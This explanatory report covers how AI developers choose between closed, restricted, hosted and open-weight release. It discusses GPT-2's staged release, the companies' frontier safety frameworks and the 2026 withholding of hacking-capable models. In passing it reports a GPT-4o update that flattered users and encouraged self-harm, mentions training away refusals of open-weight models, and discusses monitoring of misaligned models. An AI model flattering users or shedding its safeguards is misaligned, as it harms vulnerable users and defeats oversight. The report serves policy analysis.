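# How AI developers decide which models are too hazardous to release

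## What it means to release a model

After training a model, an AI developer must decide who may use it and on what terms. Developers publish some models for anyone to download and sell access to other models over the internet. They offer a few only to users they have checked and keep some for their own staff. A company that picks one of the narrower options often cites safety, saying the model could help a malicious user break into computer systems, design a pathogen or impersonate a real person. Judging such claims requires some knowledge of what each option gives users, because the options differ most in what the developer can still do after something goes wrong.

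A model's weights are a large file of numbers that the developer can keep or give away. A training program repeatedly adjusts these numbers in response to examples, and they then determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model, if at all, through a hosted service, where they send requests to computers the developer controls and get answers back.

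### The forms of access

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have used similar scales.

At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model. The developer can record every interaction, retrain the model at will and switch it off. Internal use still carries some risk. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an unreleased model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused staff access and built new tests from the failures. It later let limited use resume, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). Thieves could also take the weights from a company's servers, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up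 to December 2025.

Restricted access, which companies also call trusted access, opens a hosted model to users the developer has vetted. The developer knows who these users are and can revoke their access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such programmes for security teams and life scientists. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company by default keeps data from these users for 30 days to monitor for misuse. In return, vetted users often get a model with weaker safeguards, so the developer relies partly on vetting to prevent misuse that it would otherwise try to block. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) page describes a programme that gives security professionals a model with "reduced blocking classifiers", which are programs that detect and stop risky requests.

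General hosted access is open to anyone who signs up. Some developers offer only an app, others offer an application programming interface (API) through which customers' own software can send requests, and some also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and pointed out that the same hackers could have run downloaded weights on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen them. The developer can also easily change a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively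 and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. But users still find prompts that get past the safeguards, and a developer cannot take back an answer it has already sent.

A developer loses most of that control when it makes a model's weights downloadable. Users can leave out any filters supplied with the model and train away its refusals of harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have removed refusals from thousands of open-weight text models, and expect technical defences to make harmful fine-tuning laborious at best, since enough of it on enough data undoes any safeguard. The developer has no central record of what people ask and cannot make them install a corrected version. It keeps only limited control, through licence terms and the choice of whether to publish a successor.

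Running the largest open-weight models is expensive, which limits who can use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a user would need at least $200,000 worth of chips to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even in a compressed form. But the developer does not control this cost, and users can reduce it by renting hardware or choosing a smaller model. Small models derived from R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, run on a personal computer.

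Full publication adds the training data and code, so outsiders can check how the developer made the model and try to rebuild or improve it. This matters a good deal for science but less for misuse, because the weights are already enough to run or alter a model. Most models called "open source" are not fully published, and some that are, such as BigScience's BLOOM, still have licences that restrict their use.

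A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, whether or not it also releases the data and code. It can withdraw a hosted model from everyone by shutting it down, but a downloaded copy works without the developer. After OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, users came to download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot withdraw those copies. Sites that host models can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual abusers, but a determined abuser can find a copy elsewhere. Published code and data cannot be recalled either, but without the weights, only someone who can pay for the training can turn them into a working model.

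A developer that hosts a model can tighten its safeguards after seeing early misuse, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them. Before publishing, it has to estimate what other people might do with the model after altering it, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing that includes deliberately retraining the model for harmful purposes. This is also why disputes over open weights often focus on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

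### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to publish it in full. Hugh Zhang's critical article in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), described this as the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open-source its work in the name of safety.

GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue a given opening for several paragraphs, more or less on topic. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of its samples were reasonable, even on topics common in its training data. OpenAI released a research paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training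 code. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss publication norms.

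Over the next nine months OpenAI carried out what it called a staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that four research institutions studied the larger versions during that time, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface that returned only text.

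Some of the findings weighed against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a deployed detector would likely need to reach at least 99.9%. But readers surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave text from the version already public. OpenAI said this small difference inclined it towards release, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

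That last finding is weaker evidence than it may seem. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, where they saw people talk about misusing GPT-2 but not build anything. They acknowledged that state-backed groups were much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The absence of visible misuse could also mean either that the delay helped or that the model was never much of a threat.

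OpenAI took measurements but had set no level at which it would stop releasing models. In May it listed the factors it was considering, including ease of use, demand for beneficial uses and the likelihood that others would replicate the model, but gave no cut-off for any of them. In August, in the announcement that released the next model, it wrote that new evidence of how convincing synthetic text could be had made it more cautious about releasing language models. Each decision seems to have rested on a comparison with what was already available, which kept growing. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had published larger models.

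Reactions split roughly by profession. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision to withhold the model as an attempt to create hype and a blow to academic openness, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the effort to develop norms, even if this particular model was not especially risky. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to hints of danger without evidence. Zhang thought that restricting access makes sense for technologies that destroy physically, such as nuclear weapons, but that wide knowledge is the better protection against technologies that deceive. Photo editing, he argued, lost much of its power to mislead once everybody knew about Photoshop. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient, answered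 that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Zhang's analogy probably works better for a single doctored picture than for spam, which does harm through its volume and which even a sceptical public has to sort through. He also suggested that OpenAI commit to a publication date. In August, OpenAI said only that it currently planned to release the full model in a few months, and warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

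### Danger, safeguards and access

Press coverage of GPT-2 popularised the phrase "too dangerous to release". It runs together three judgements that can come apart.

A developer that judges a model dangerous is judging what it could help someone with bad intentions do if nothing stood in the way. Tests can partly establish this, but they cannot establish how people will use the model's abilities. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian or defensive uses as well as military or harmful ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them. Even OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was dual-use, since a propagandist could use it to practise evading detection.

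Safeguards are the measures around the model, such as refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring, so a developer's judgement that they are inadequate can change while the model stays the same. Whether a form of access is too wide depends on who would get the model and whether the developer could take it back. OpenAI's 2026 pause shows that even access limited to a company's own staff can be too wide.

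Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic considered the underlying ability capable of causing serious damage in either case. Two months earlier, it had said that it did not plan to make a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, and that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of that class at scale, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Anthropic did not have to judge the ability less dangerous before giving the public access.

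When a developer releases a model's weights openly, users can remove most of its safeguards, so the developer has to decide whether to release it based largely on what the model can do without them.

Governments make similar decisions through export controls, laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use items. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

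Three explanations might account for how developers decide what to release, and each predicts a different pattern. If developers follow consistent rules, models with similar abilities and safeguards should get similar access, regardless of which company made them and whether they produce text, voices or proteins. If measured capability drives the decisions, access should change when test results change, and the developer should be able to name the result that changed its mind. If commercial interest drives them, companies should hold models back when they lose little by doing so, and widen access once a rival's release has removed the advantage of waiting.

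More than one of these explanations can apply to the same arrangement. Hosted access brings in money and also lets a developer cut off abusers, and OpenAI gave both reasons for selling GPT-3 through an API in 2020. Cases in which safety and revenue favour different forms of access are the best evidence of a developer's motives.

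## The developers' written thresholds

Several leading AI developers have published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, are the closest thing the companies have to written rules for release. OpenAI had nothing like one when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. A framework sets at least part of the rule in advance, which makes it harder for a company eager to launch a product to explain away a worrying test result.

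Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times; its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI last overhauled its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Meta published a framework in February 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI published one that August.

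### From a test to a decision

Google describes in the most detail how it sets its thresholds. It starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm with a model's help and how. In biology, Google worries most about would-be attackers with low to medium resources. Its staff trace the main routes to severe harm and work out the minimum abilities a model would need to make one of them possible. That minimum becomes the capability threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026, Google added lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

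The developers then test their models. Google gives the model extra tools and computing time, because a determined attacker would do the same. Anthropic runs some of its tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the biological tests of Claude Mythos Preview included attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, trials of how much the model helped people with virology protocols, and automated question sets.

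Google's thresholds refer to extra harm in the world, which no test measures, so a test score cannot settle whether a model has crossed one. Google therefore also sets an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before the critical level. When a model reaches it, staff, sometimes with outside experts, judge how close the model is to the critical level. They may add safeguards, or they may decide that the model is still far from that level and raise the alert threshold. Raising it is reasonable if the test was too easy, but it means that the only response to a model reaching the alert threshold can be to set a higher one.

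If the model has reached the critical level, Google secures the weights against theft and adds safeguards to the service itself, such as monitoring and user verification. Staff then estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. They can consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how many people will get access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies already offer. Google concedes that these assessments will often be partly subjective.

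Someone must then decide whether to release the model. Google assigns this decision to an "appropriate governance function" that its policy does not identify. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Under OpenAI's April 2025 text, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, executives responsible for revenue therefore also make the final decision about risk.

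### The thresholds compared

The table condenses the thresholds. OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. The wording of its Critical level for hacking follows OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 texts.

| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons of catastrophic potential. A further level: lets a well-funded team create a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need | No threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research |
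| Google, version 3.1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. A further level: can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | High: as useful to each researcher as a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research |
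| Meta, February 2025 | Uniquely enables a catastrophic outcome, such as unskilled people making known weapons | Uniquely enables a catastrophic outcome, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network | No threshold |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers 1 in 20 or more of the restricted requests in a test | The same limit | No threshold |

The biological thresholds are the most alike. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all worry about a model that lets people with modest skills or means do what previously took an expert. Anthropic and OpenAI add a higher level for novel weapons. Anthropic's version applies to weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and the model would replace specialists who number only in the hundreds worldwide.

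xAI's 2025 rule worked differently, because it measured the safeguard. A model could become far more dangerous and still pass, so long as it went on refusing. That has the merit of being a number that anyone with the test could check. But it would tell xAI little about a model whose weights it planned to publish, since users can train refusals away.

The policies differ most over hacking. Anthropic has no threshold for it, although hacking ability was the main reason it gave for withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does have a threshold for hacking, and in the same year OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for hacking, the first model it had put there.

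The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary:

| Developer | What must happen | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biology: keep classifiers, user vetting, bug bounties and security at least as strong as now. AI research: log and monitor critical development work, pursue much stronger security, publish externally reviewed risk reports | A duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
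| Google | Apply safeguards and write a safety case before external release | A finding that the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: adequate safeguards during development as well | A finding that safeguards are insufficient |
| Meta | High: keep the model internal while reducing the risk. Critical: stop development | Reaching High, unless safeguards bring the risk down |

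None of these companies names an ability that would rule out a model's release, however good the safeguards. In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that if a model were reaching a critical level and Google lacked the right mitigations, "then we would not be launching". She added that Google had not yet reached that point.

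OpenAI applied this condition to Astra. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might be at the Critical level, the top of the company's scale. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the finding and set out the stronger safeguards that release would require. Astra is now publicly available. The added protection was expensive, and Constantin estimated that the new monitoring would take about 20% extra computing. This is some evidence that a written threshold can make a company spend money it would rather not spend.

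### From safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's promise was stronger until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into standard packages called AI Safety Levels. A model that crossed a given capability threshold needed the next package, ASL-3, while the existing package was enough for other models.

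Such a system requires the developer to say confidently whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic was finding that hard. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force. But in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

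The new policy still has capability thresholds, but it now lists two sets of measures for each. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever its competitors do. The second set is stricter, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to it alone. For example, once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold lists security research, monitoring and reports, but no guarantee of safety.

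Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of a verdict on each model. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, both for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, on eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is low. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. A new model does not need its own report, but if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish an explanation of how it changes the risk assessment.

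Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

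This argument has some merit, and a report can also express uncertainty, which a pass mark cannot. For instance, Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of novel biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. Still, an outsider could have caught Anthropic breaking its old promise, because the ASL-3 safeguards were either in place or not. It is much harder to tell when a company has misjudged whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Anthropic also describes the new safety goals in its published roadmap as "not hard commitments".

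Anthropic began loosening its policy before version 3.0. In October 2024 it dropped its requirement to use tests specified in advance, along with a rule that models stay a fixed distance below each threshold. It argued that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large that margin should be.

Anthropic's remaining duty to hold back models appears in an appendix about competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI-research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment covers the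 case in which a competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards, which is roughly the case that motivated the rewrite. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

### A threshold met by forecast

The new policy has since had its first serious test, over the AI-research threshold. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff, or if AI progress reaches double the baseline rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The doubling refers to results, not to how productive researchers feel. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold each year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one.

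Anthropic has rewritten this definition more than once. In version 3.1, it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if that progress is much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in these cases progress might continue at the same pace.

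The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) recounted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

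A few days after that review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in a 10 November filing for its planned stock market listing, and Zinner found no separate one on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects as well as one it observes.

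Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is already done. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts about future models.

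Crossing the threshold did not by itself forbid a release. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and whether it now had to delay anything depended on what it believed about its competitors. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a slowdown. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay to training. Anthropic had reserved the freedom to take either step, but the policy's fixed rules may not have required it.

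### When a rival releases first

Most of these frameworks let a developer consider what its competitors have released. Google does this as an ordinary part of estimating the remaining risk. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if another company's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. Google may also accept less security for a model's weights than it recommends if comparable models have weaker protection, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

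In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta did not need a separate clause about other developers' releases, because its thresholds applied only to models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. An ability that people could already get elsewhere might therefore not count.

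Anthropic allows the argument but attaches conditions. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though it might not delay a release in the meantime.

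The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk. Withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equivalent, and it denies defenders a useful tool. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight. It is weaker when the rival only offers a hosted service, because the rival may later fix its safeguards, and attackers could then switch to the second weak service. Two companies could also gradually weaken their safeguards by each citing the other, without either model having become safer.

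These clauses partly undo another feature of the frameworks, their fixed baselines. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, OpenAI's biological threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a threshold from rising as powerful models spread. When a company then compares its release with what rivals currently offer, the risk it accepts rises with the spread of those models anyway.

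Marginal-risk clauses make a company's motives harder to judge. A company that widens access after a competitor's launch, with no new test result, may be chasing customers or applying its clause in good faith. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company publishes its reasoning, as Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would.

### What the frameworks leave out

Each policy covers only very large harms. Anthropic's covers threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other misuse to the company's usage rules. OpenAI's 2025 text defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Using a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account or making a fake sexual image of a real person falls far below these thresholds, though such harms are already common. Google comes closest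 to an exception with a threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, but it calls this threshold exploratory and still requires harm on a severe scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025.

Specialised models also mostly fall outside these frameworks. Google's framework is for "frontier" models, the most capable general systems, though Google may check whether a model behind the frontier has become capable enough to need a full assessment. A program that designs proteins or copies voices can be dangerous in one respect but unremarkable in every other. Its developer may also be a university group or a small company with no framework.

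Developers can also skip part of the process for restricted releases. Google normally assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before anyone outside the company uses it, but a footnote allows it to skip that assessment for "low-risk" external releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible reviewers accept the remaining risk. In July 2026, when Google was widening access to its models for researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations, Axios reported that these releases counted as low-risk and restricted rather than as public deployments. This group is much broader than a few testers. Vetting lowers the risk, but these users are also among the most likely to ask for a model's strongest biological abilities. By contrast, Anthropic ran and published a detailed assessment of Mythos Preview even though it limited the model to a small group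 of partners.

Rules for use by a company's own staff vary. For biological and hacking misuse, Google requires its safeguards to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level only before external release, and relies on background checks and access restrictions to manage the risk from employees. For the risk that the model itself might misbehave, Google extends the requirement to risky internal uses. OpenAI went further in covering internal use after its troubles in the summer of 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model passes from one stage to the next.

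## General models held back for their hacking ability

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited access to a model because it was good at hacking. This ability is hard to separate from the skills that make such models worth buying. Anthropic, for example, attributed the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, read its data or take it over, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's makers don't yet know about. Finding one helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders then have more left to do, because they must write a fix and install it on every affected machine before an attacker finds the same flaw. All three companies have therefore presented limited release as a head start for defenders.

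### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. This was its first such review, prompted by worrying early signs from training. On 7 April it announced that only selected partners would get the model.

Anthropic's best evidence was the flaws the model found in real software. The company reported that over a few weeks, mostly without human steering, the model had found thousands of zero-days (previously unknown flaws), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million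 times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers have since fixed the flaws described in these three programs. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a code that lets it prove later what it had found, so outsiders could not immediately check the total.

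Benchmark results were less dramatic. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source projects from a short description. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 0.83 over 1,507 tasks, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Mythos Preview also solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking contests, in all ten attempts at each, so those challenges can't measure how much further its ability goes.

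The jump looked larger in a test based on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task into a formal test of 250 trials. Mythos Preview could use four different bugs to run code of its choosing, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, so success fell well short of taking over a real user's machine.

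The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that it succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

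But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it had access to their networks, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic published, found that the model could not find any new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The OpenBSD and Linux flaws suggest that even carefully maintained software was at risk, though finding a flaw in code is only one part of breaking into a defended network.

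Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited participants to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced.

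Anthropic gave these partners a model with few barriers. Its classifiers sorted suspicious requests into three groups: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; risky work with some honest uses, such as developing exploits; and everyday security work, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic used the classifiers to monitor the partners, not to block their requests. For future public models with strong hacking skills, it planned to block the first group and much of the exploit development, so by April it had an outline of how it might sell such a model to everyone.

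Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to around 200. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new organisations came from 15 countries and industries such as power, healthcare and communications, and that Anthropic declined to name them. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

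Giving defenders more access does not automatically make software safer. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many organisations in the near term by finding and exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them. If patching is the bottleneck, a head start of a few weeks helps defenders less than the number of flaws found might suggest.

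### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whether it might act against its developer's intentions, and whether it could greatly speed up research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Hacking by the model's users was not one of the threats it assessed under the policy.

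Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over its hacking ability, although it had no threshold for hacking. It did have a written threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed it. It responded to that uncertainty with classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls on who could be exempt from them, and then judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

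The state of Anthropic's safeguards probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic had long used classifiers to guard against requests about biological weapons, but Opus 4.6, its best public model in April, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Anthropic mentioned this later in a note to a test result. Malicious hacking requests are also harder to tell apart from legitimate ones, because security staff routinely look for flaws.

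The policy also focuses on enormous harms. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for regulatory purposes, which includes financial damage of $1 billion. It estimated that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, so an increase of only 0.2% would reach that threshold while remaining far below the scale of harm the policy addresses. A company that held models back only when its catastrophe policy applied would therefore release models that enable a great deal of ordinary crime.

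The footnote is evidence that Anthropic was willing to be more careful than its written policy required. It is also strong evidence against the claim that written thresholds drive Anthropic's release decisions. The company used its own judgement, and could have released the model without breaking the policy. Anthropic had named no level of hacking ability at which it would withhold a model, so it also had no stated level at which it would stop withholding one. Its only condition for release was better safeguards, and it would decide for itself when they were good enough.

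The model's measured ability explains the decision better. Anthropic tested the model during internal use, found that it could discover and exploit zero-days on its own, and cited those findings as the reason for limiting access. However, no particular score determined the decision. Most of the company's hacking benchmarks had become too easy to be useful, and it acknowledged that it relied increasingly on subjective judgement to assess capability.

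### OpenAI's trusted access

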